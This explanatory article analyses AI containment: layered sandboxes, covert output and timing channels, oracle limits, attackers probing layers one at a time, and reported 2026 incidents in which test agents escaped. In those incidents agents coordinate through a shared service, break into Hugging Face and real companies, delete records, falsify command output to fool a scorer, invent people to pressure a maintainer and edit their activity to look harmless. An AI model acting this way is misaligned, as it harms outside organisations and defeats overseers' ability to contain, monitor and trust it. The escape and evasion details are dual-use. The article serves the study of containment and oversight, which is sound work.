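Babcock and colleagues propose nesting barriers inside one another. An AI program might run with restricted permissions inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one, in a room with no network connection. The system could then exploit a flaw in the virtual machine only after escaping its restricted permissions. Alarms in the outer layers are meant to detect that first escape, so that developers can shut the system down before it gets further. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues also recommend using different kinds of layers, so that one flaw doesn't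 compromise them all.

The system's answers can bypass every layer of containment at once. If the system is allowed to produce pictures, it could hide a message in one, or design one that exploits a flaw in the software that displays it. Babcock and colleagues consider such routes more important to defend than the ordinary ones, because they leave the container with fewer effective layers of protection than it appears to have.

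### Oracles with only a few possible answers

One strict safeguard is to let the system answer only a small number of multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues think this would stop it from persuading people to let it out, but would also make it much less useful.

The total amount of information matters as well as the size of each answer. Suppose an oracle answers 1,000 questions with four options each. At 2 bits per answer, the series carries 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of ordinary text. That is enough for a persuasive message, but an operator who sees only the letters A to D would have to decode it before it could persuade her. The larger risk is still that the answers gradually steer her work.

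The timing of the answers is also a channel, much like the ones Lampson worried about. If the oracle can reply at any second within a minute, and the operator can see when it does, the timing can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 60, or about 5.9 bits, nearly three times as much as the answer itself. Showing every answer exactly one minute after the question removes this channel.

Operators can also restore the machine to a clean state after each question, so the system that answers question 400 remembers nothing of question 399. This makes a plan that spans many questions harder to carry out but not impossible, since identical copies might tend to make the same choices without communicating.

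### Using the system rarely

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collects more than fifty containment ideas and arranges them like the defences of a nuclear power plant. Engineers design a reactor to keep its chain reaction steady, not to withstand an unlimited one. If detectors detect a rise in neutrons, cadmium rods drop into the reactor and absorb them. If the rods fail, pumps add water, which also absorbs neutrons. The concrete building and the thirty-kilometre exclusion zone are weaker defences in case all of these fail.

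Turchin's first level of defence for AI is a design that fails safely. The second limits the system's abilities and stops it if it starts to improve itself or turn against its owners. The third is the box, and the fourth is a set of ways to stop a system that has already escaped. He relies most on the second level because he thinks almost nothing would stop a system that had improved itself without limit.

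Turchin hopes that operators can catch what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, the moment when an apparently cooperative system starts to work against them. A system can't hide its thoughts before it decides to, so the decision should be visible, though perhaps only for a millisecond. This would work only if people or monitoring software could read the system's reasoning, and Turchin grants that most neural networks are opaque. There would also be no decision to catch if the system had learned during training to mislead people without ever deciding to.

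His most useful idea is to limit how often people use the system. A self-driving car has to make good decisions continuously. If it is allowed one fatal mistake per million hours and makes one decision a second, its error rate must be below one in 3.6 billion. An oracle might have to answer only a thousand important questions. If each answer has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that all thousand are safe is 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90%.

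That figure is poor if the catastrophe is extinction, but it shows that limited use can make up for some unreliability. Turchin also suggests asking the system to write a narrow program, such as one that searches for life-extending drugs. People could use that program as often as they liked after running the dangerous system only once. They would still have to check the program, since a hostile system could hide something in it.

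### Repeated use and shared causes

If a barrier has a chance *p* of failing in each use, and the uses are independent, it survives *n* uses with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A barrier that fails 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 uses. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to fail no more than about once in 100,000 uses.

AI companies use their systems far more often than Turchin's oracle would be used. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models, according to a post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). If containment failed once in 10,000 runs, a company should expect about fourteen failures in 141,006 runs. For a 99% chance of no failures, it would need a barrier that fails less than once in 14 million runs. Most failures would do little harm with today's models, but a company that tested a superintelligence as often as companies now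 test their models could not rely on rare use for safety.

Layering barriers appears to solve this problem, because three mediocre barriers together seem to do better than one good one. If three independent barriers each fail 5% of the time, all three fail together once in 8,000 cases (0.05<sup>3</sup>).

But layers often share a weakness. One administrator may have set them all up, or they may all run on the same operating system. Suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from one such cause, which defeats all three layers at once. The shared cause then occurs in 0.5% of uses, and each layer fails independently in another 4.5%. Those independent failures coincide in only 0.009% of uses, so all three layers fail together in about 0.51%. This is about forty times the rate for fully independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

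| Design | Chance of complete failure in one use | Chance of surviving 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier that fails 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 37% |
| Three independent layers, 5% each | 0.0125% | 88% |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared | 0.51% | 0.6% |
| Four layers, a tenth of failures shared | 0.50% | 0.7% |
| Three layers, a hundredth of failures shared | 0.06% | 54% |

A fourth layer with the same weakness barely reduces the chance of complete failure. Cutting the shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth makes complete failure about eight times rarer, which is why Babcock and colleagues want different kinds of layers.

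One safeguard can interfere with another. Willison reports that in August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tricked Anthropic's coding agent into running malicious software, despite an automatic check on the agent's commands. In a few runs the agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the software, but the check blocked its command.

### Attackers that search for weak points

These calculations assume that failures happen at random and at a fixed rate. That is reasonable for a worn valve, but not for a system that is trying to get out. Suppose a filter misses 50 of 1,000 harmful messages in a test. It fails on 5% of harmful messages chosen at random, but an attacker who learns which 50 it missed can get through every time.

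An attacker can also defeat the layers one at a time. Three layers that each fail 5% of the time are like a lock with three dials of twenty positions each. A thief who learns nothing until all three dials are right faces 8,000 combinations and needs about 4,000 tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, he never needs more than 60. Multiplying the failure rates together is right when the attacker gets no such signal, but it makes containment look much more reliable than it is when a system can tell that it has got through a layer.

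An alarm restores much of the lost protection. The thief still opens the clicking lock about 8% of the time if the alarm catches one wrong try in ten, but only about 0.1% of the time if it catches half. Good detection may therefore add more protection than another layer would, if somebody responds to the alarm.

Tests are better at predicting how often a barrier will fail by accident than whether it will hold against an adversary. Even for accidents, a developer needs about 300,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the barrier fails less than once in 100,000 uses. Babcock and colleagues suggest putting a security researcher in the AI's position to see what she can do. This is a better test, but it still measures the barrier only against a human.

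### Limits that no intelligence can overcome

Some protections don't get weaker as the attacker gets smarter. Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of RAND, an American research organisation, build on this in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, where they hypothesise that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are sensible and feasible. They want to base safeguards on limits from mathematics and physics, so that an attack takes longer, needs more resources and is easier to notice, but they don't expect perfect containment.

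They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. At first AIvan can only find stored keys, but it becomes steadily more capable until it can invent new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment against radio leaks, and adopting encryption that should resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of truly random digits that only the two of them have.

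Suppose Alice wants to send the number 4172 and the next digits on the pad are 9358. She adds each pair of digits and keeps only the last digit of each sum, which gives 3420. Bob subtracts the pad digits in the same way to recover her message. AIvan intercepts 3420, but every four-digit message would produce that number with exactly one set of pad digits, and all sets are equally likely. However intelligent AIvan is, it therefore can't learn anything from the number about which message she sent.

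People can still misuse the pad. Soviet agencies reused some of their pad pages in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of the messages. AIvan could also ignore the pad and persuade Alice to tell it what she wrote. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that a secret can require several people to act together.

For example, three keepers could share the digit 7 from a code. Two of them hold random digits, say 3 and 8, and the third holds 6, so that the sum, 17, ends in 7. Any two keepers who pool their digits still learn nothing about the code, since the third digit could be anything. If AIvan has a 20% chance of persuading each keeper, and the chances are independent, it persuades all three only 0.8% of the time. In the other 99.2% of cases, at least one keeper refuses and can raise the alarm. But if one keeper falls ill, everybody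 is locked out. Requiring only two keepers would solve this but raise AIvan's chance to about 10%.

The same argument can also persuade every keeper. If one time in twenty AIvan finds an argument that would convince anyone, such as that only it can stop a deadly epidemic, its chance of success can't fall below 5%, however many keepers there are. The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* quotes the RAND report's conclusion that AIvan's chance "can be reliably made into a vanishingly small chance of success". The commentator isn't sure this is true but would be excited if it were.

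The commentator mainly objects that many of RAND's safeguards have already failed against ordinary people. The computer worm Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and attackers can get past encryption and radio shielding by manipulating the people who use them. Limiting how much data can get out may not help if a superintelligence needs to send only a little. The commentator therefore rejects RAND's suggestion that existing safeguards "might be sufficient to also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent".

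This objection is strong against that suggestion but weaker against the hypothesis as a whole. The failures were in how people applied the protections. Stuxnet didn't break a law of physics, and nobody has broken a correctly used one-time pad. But a superintelligence would also attack the way people apply protections, and the mathematical limits cover only a small part of what needs protecting. Hiding a password from an AI is much easier than protecting a power grid that has to obey the commands of thousands of employees.

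The commentator adds that careful security reviews may take years, which people won't have if AI improves very quickly. But unlike a box, protections of this kind would also work against criminals and models that anyone can download.

### The dispute over sandboxes in 2026

In 2026 AI agents got out of several companies' test environments, and the design of ordinary sandboxes, the restricted environments in which companies run untrusted software, became an urgent question. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that virtual machines, a common choice, won't work. He cited a test by the security firm Trail of Bits, in which OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of virtual machines often enough to convince the tester. The tester blamed the number of features that an attacker can exploit, including ones as innocuous as a display.

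Thomas Ptacek, another security specialist, thought the sandboxes were simply poor. In a comment that Willison quotes, he said a freely downloadable model from 2025, with the right tools, could have made the kind of escape that OpenAI reported. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. Both views could be right, because Trail of Bits tested off-the-shelf products, and a stripped-down container might do much better.

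Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Publishing the designs would help people judge them. In an interview for Harvard's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a researcher sympathised with OpenAI's likely reluctance to describe its sandbox in detail, but pointed out that if it did, more people would be looking for problems. Babcock and colleagues make a similar case for independent review, citing Schneier's maxim that anyone can invent a security system that he himself can't break. But a published design might reach the next model through its training data, so developers have some reason to keep the details of their alarms secret.

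The cryptographer Matthew Green points to a problem that stronger sandboxes around each agent would not solve. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), he notes that OpenAI's agents used the one service they could all reach as a message board. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green explains that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another there, which changed what the recipients did.

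Green compares this to a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. A worm among AI agents would need a message that hijacks an agent, and an agent that passes the message on. Those conditions would be present if email or shared documents replaced OpenAI's shared service and people's personal assistants replaced its test agents. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on such self-copying instructions, although Green had not seen it happen outside a laboratory. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by requiring that experiments on the same hardware be unable to communicate. Companies can enforce that during tests, but customers buy assistants largely because the assistants can read and send messages.

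Other critics argue that containing an agent is different from controlling it. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, gives the example of an agent at a gym. Its permissions limited which part of the booking system it could use but not whose reservations it could act on. A better sandbox would not have helped, because the agent was using an approved channel. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach the booking system, and separate permissions have to determine what it may do there. CoSAI also wants an agent that delegates work to another agent to pass on only part of its own authority.

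Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that detection is the weak point, because people can't contain or control what they can't see, and their ability to notice a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. Sabin (2026) reports in *Forget the sandbox* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likewise wants systems whose behaviour people can observe and whose limits they can test. None of these critics gives a reason to abandon sandboxes, since something must still stop an agent with carefully limited permissions from changing them.

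The reliability a company needs also depends on how much damage its agents could do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that by May 2026 Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, a level of access Anthropic would have rejected outright a year earlier. Anthropic says that its safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing. If the chance of failure fell from 1% to 0.1% while the possible damage grew twentyfold, the expected damage would double. Better barriers may therefore leave a company no safer if it responds to each improvement by giving its agents more access.

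### Containment up to some level of capability

Many of these proposals fit a middle position, in which containment can hold systems only up to some level of capability. Turchin thinks many independent measures could probably contain a human-level AI but might not contain a superintelligence. He suggests there may be a safe operating threshold, below which an AI is useful but can't break its container from the inside. As a rough illustration, he says people could run an oracle with an IQ of 100 a billion times without it taking over the world, but one with an IQ of 1,000 would be unsafe to run even once. He admits that IQ isn't a real measure of such minds.

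Babcock and colleagues think engineers could probably fix every flaw that is easy enough for a human to find, but they see no reason to expect existing products to withstand anything smarter than a human. Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, likewise thinks it is hard to restrict what an AI can do mainly because it may use strategies no human would have thought of. Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more optimistic and hope some safeguards will work however intelligent the AI is.

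The threshold depends on both the container and what the system is good at. Turchin lists skills such as programming, knowledge of the world, and general problem-solving, and notes that strength in one may make up for weakness in another. A container that fails against a model with expert hacking skills might therefore hold a model that is better at science but knows little about computers. Developers could study advanced reasoning more safely in such a model, but they have little commercial reason to do so because programming is one of the skills their customers most want.

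If there is such a threshold, containment is a temporary aid to alignment. Developers can use it while they study systems it can still hold, but they have to learn how to align stronger systems before building them. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* proposes doing the alignment training inside a secure container, in case the system's abilities rise suddenly.

The more a system's capability can jump in one round of training, the further below the container's limit developers have to stop. Imagine that a container holds systems up to 100 on some scale of capability, that tests may underestimate a system by up to 10 points, and that each round of training adds up to 5. The developers can safely start another round only if the last test result was 85 or less. If a round might add 30 points, they have to stop at 60. The systems they can safely study may then be too weak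 to teach them much about the ones they can't contain.

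## The containment failures of 2026

The AI systems that escaped containment in 2026 were well short of superintelligence, and nearly all were taking hacking tests. Developers run these tests on new models to find out how dangerous the models could be. In a typical test, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, which testers call a flag. Developers usually switch off the filters that would stop a customer's model from hacking, so that they can measure the most the tested model can do. Preventing harm then depends more on the container.

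### From a missing file to Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its tests and much of its training in sandboxes. Each agent was a copy of a model working on its own task, and in most runs OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. Many also had no approved access to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe how agents turned that service into a message board and then into a way out of the sandboxes.

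The trouble began with tasks that the agents had no legitimate way to finish. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online through the package service and failed, but it left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which also needed a file it couldn't reach, left a note in the service asking other agents for the file. By the next day, agents were finding such notes and adding their own. On 26 May agents used the service to reach the internet, partly by using what they had learned from the notes.

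Staff saw some of this at the time. In late May an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package service, and the next day a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

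On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. Responders found signs of the takeover the next day, took the service offline and blocked the route they knew about. They then rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the response didn't know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although other people at the company had seen the board twice by then.

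By 8 July agents had built a new message board and found another way to get online. On 10 July one found working Hugging Face account credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. Over the next three days agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained internal data and more credentials. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the attack involved roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute, and that the agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

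Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring flagged the attack, and it shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it did not yet know whose AI had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

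Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster. An alert that day started an investigation. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It had linked its agents to the attack 69 days after the first note between them, 55 days after they first got online and 10 days after they found the Hugging Face credentials.

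### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

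The agents were trying to pass their test. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper that describes the test, and they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to fool this check. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked.

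OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An agent could have passed just by submitting the flag, so the intrusion did not raise the agents' scores.

The two investigations differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that agents were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think learning about the scorer mattered more. Wijk's team had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The team didn't check these classifications closely and found the two motives hard to separate.

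The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent did so and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. Others set odd limits on what they would do. One asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and a second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. The first agent obeyed, and the attack continued. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that alerted a human, and at most six that considered it.

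Some agents falsified the records of what they had done. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents made a command appear to return output that it hadn't. The cases the investigators found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer. Agents also often tried to get around automated security checks. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people, such as a bland description attached to malicious code. Still, the falsified records were a separate containment failure under Babcock and colleagues' definition, which includes keeping a test's observations trustworthy.

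This investigation was limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and nearly all their evidence came from 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes that restriction to OpenAI. The researchers did not assess the missed warnings or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

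### OpenAI's explanation

The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Giving up on such a task does no harm, but these agents rarely did. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it let some agents reason far longer than its products allow. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to end up on the message board.

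Training had also rewarded cheating. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, and OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and serious cases of unapproved communication, such as sharing data between agents, became more common during training that contributed to the research model. Some of that training happened while the first message board and the first route to the internet were still open, so the early failure may have helped teach the model how to cause the later one.

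This account is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own and rests mostly on patterns the company found in its records afterwards. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

The container's design also contributed. Two safeguards that looked separate, keeping agents apart and keeping them offline, both depended on the package service, so its weaknesses defeated both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

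OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be right, although it is easier to catch an incident when you already know what it looked like. Alerts also only help if people act on them, and the June alert did not lead to action. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also shut down the research model and paused some training of newer models.

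### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made them public on 30 July. Anthropic had told Claude in the instructions for each test that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that had built the tests.

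In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. It attacked the real company instead, obtained credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

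In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It eventually identified the target as real and stopped.

Anthropic at first regarded these incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had acted on false information. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude claimed to believe. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

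The main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed what they could see. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the incident, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system. A false statement in the instructions can't explain that difference, because the copies and the original were the same model looking at the same evidence.

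The other two models responded differently. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic first presented the model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign, but now thinks the decision may have been luck.

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done, but one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because Claude's reasoning convinced it that the internet was simulated. A model that reasons its way to a false conclusion can therefore mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning, without intending to.

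The first search had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, unable to abort its task, had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. None of the four victims is known to have raised an alarm, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing.

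### The UK institute, Meta and Google

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

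In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July and set off a security alert on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert.

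A mistake in their instructions led some of the agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the exercise without going beyond it. But others behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI isn't sure whether or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Bruce Schneier writes in Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the behaviour was clearly beyond the scope of the assignment but broke no explicit prohibition.

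AISI says this was not an escape, since no agent tried to break out of the sandbox that protected AISI's other systems. It was still a containment failure if AISI had approved the connection only for downloading tools, because the agents went beyond that use, but not if the boundary was the edge of AISI's own network, which held. The first reading fits AISI's stated purpose better, although no technical barrier enforced that limit.

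Meta and Google have confirmed incidents that look more like Anthropic's. In a statement in Cybersecurity Docket's *Meta*, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' servers in May, during another test that Irregular had apparently misconfigured. It reportedly took no information. Google confirmed the incident in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google was by then one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse. The same contractor was involved at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so it would be a mistake to count these as three independent failures.

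### Defeated barriers and missing ones

| Case | Intended barrier | What failed | What the system appeared to believe | Concealment | Time to detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No internet access, and no contact between agents | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared service | Many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds | Falsified records to fool the scorer, rarely to fool people | First signs seen within about two weeks, link to Hugging Face made after 69 days | Data, code and credentials taken from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own systems compromised |
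| Anthropic | No internet access | Connection left open by mistake | Varied from "this is simulated" to "this is real but part of the exercise" | None found | About three months for the April case, about seven for the January one | Intrusions at several organisations, with data taken and records deleted at one |
| AISI | Sandbox around AISI's systems, with internet access allowed | Agents misused the access they had | Unclear | Fake identities, and activity edited to look harmless | About three days | None found |
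| Meta | No internet access | Misconfigured test | – | – | – | Weakness exploited in one outside service |
| Google | No internet access | Misconfigured test | – | – | – | Three companies' servers entered, reportedly with nothing taken |

OpenAI had tested the sandbox meant to keep its agents off the internet, but the agents got past it by combining flaws that nobody had known about. After engineers closed one route, the agents were back online the day after testing resumed.

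Anthropic's tests had no such barrier, only an incorrect statement in the instructions. Claude used basic methods to break into poorly defended companies, but it never had to get out of a closed sandbox, so the incidents don't show whether it could have. The open connection explains how Claude reached those companies, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking one that it knew was real.

A missing barrier is much easier to find and fix than an undiscovered flaw in an existing one. Before a test starts, an engineer can try to load a web page from inside the sandbox, and if the page appears, the connection is open. No comparable check can rule out undiscovered flaws. But agents that attack a barrier tend to leave signs, and OpenAI's set off an alert and caused an outage. Nothing breaks when the connection is already open, which may be why Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for months.

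OpenAI's case includes both kinds of failure. The agents built the first message board using credentials that OpenAI had given them, in a service where all of them could leave files, so they didn't have to exploit any flaw. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart but had put nothing in place to stop them from leaving each other notes.

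## What one failure is evidence for

AI systems got into real companies' computers both when Anthropic's barrier was missing and when OpenAI's was defeated. To learn from an escape, investigators need to establish separately whether the barrier was sound, what the system could do, what it was disposed to do once it had the chance, and how good detection was. A problem with each would require a different repair, and investigators can often tell these factors apart by changing one and keeping the rest the same.

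### Changing one thing at a time

Investigators can judge a barrier by putting a different system behind it. In Anthropic's tests, almost any system that looked for a connection would have found one, so the barrier was missing regardless of what Claude was like. OpenAI's case is more mixed. OpenAI found that two agents had independently taken control of the machine surrounding their sandbox, so the sandbox failed twice. OpenAI's network controls then stopped one of the agents from reaching the internet, until it got around them through the package service.

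An escape also shows the minimum that a system can do under the conditions in which it happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days and shared what they found. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long time. The incident is therefore better evidence about large groups of agents than about a single copy.

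It is much weaker evidence about the limits of these agents' abilities. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, but many of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. By then all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped or whether they would have succeeded with more time.

Investigators can test for disposition by keeping the situation the same and changing the model. Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that had no solution within its stated limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as faking an identity or breaking into another organisation's system. Seven other Claude models did so in 12% to 39%. Every model faced the same test, so the test can't explain that gap. But the rates themselves are probably too high, because an automated auditor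 was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that misbehaved said they thought the situation was at least partly fake.

Detection requires somebody to notice a signal, understand it and act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. These are different faults, because a more sensitive alarm would not have made staff act on the June alert. At Anthropic the weakness was in understanding. One of its monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it was given only the actions and their results, but only about 1% when it was also given the model's reasoning.

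### A worked example

Disposition is usually the hardest of these to establish, because the same escape can come from very different motives. A system that escapes may resist human control in general, pursue its task recklessly, or behave ordinarily under a false belief, for example that everything it can reach is part of the test.

Before the escape, the investigators give these explanations probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. They think a resistant system would escape half the time, a reckless one 40% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time. These numbers are all invented. After the escape, the investigators use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities. They multiply each starting probability by the chance of an escape under that explanation, then scale the results to add up to one.

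In an example with 1,000 systems, 100 are resistant, 600 are reckless and 300 are ordinary. Of these, 50 resistant, 240 reckless and 30 ordinary systems escape. The 320 that escape are therefore 16% resistant, 75% reckless and 9% ordinary.

| Explanation | Before the escape | Chance of an escape | After the escape | Chance of no concealment seen | After both observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
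| General resistance to control | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Reckless pursuit of the task | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary conduct, false belief | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

A resistant system is the most likely to escape, but resistance is still an unlikely explanation after an escape, partly because it was unlikely beforehand and partly because reckless systems escape nearly as often. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another, is only 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 for resistance over recklessness. It is 4 for recklessness over a false belief, so the escape is much stronger evidence against a false belief than for resistance.

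People who agree about all of this can still reach different conclusions if they started with different probabilities. Someone who began with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would put resistance at 53% after the same escape. Arguing about the incident won't resolve her disagreement with the first group of investigators, because it comes from what they each believed beforehand.

### When nobody sees any concealment

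Now suppose the investigators look for signs that the system hid what it was doing and find none. Among systems that escape, they expect 20% of resistant ones, 80% of reckless ones and 90% of ordinary ones to show no such signs. The probability that the system is resistant therefore falls from 0.16 to 0.04, which looks very reassuring.

But those figures assume that investigators notice every case of concealment. If they notice only half, a resistant system has a 60% chance of appearing open, because 20% of resistant systems hide nothing and investigators miss half of the 80% that hide something.

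| Share of concealment that investigators would notice | Resistance | Recklessness | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Half | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| A quarter | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| A tenth from resistant systems, half from the others | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

The bottom row is the most worrying, because a system that resists control may also be better at hiding it. In that case finding no concealment is no evidence against resistance at all. (It very slightly favours resistance, though rounding hides this.)

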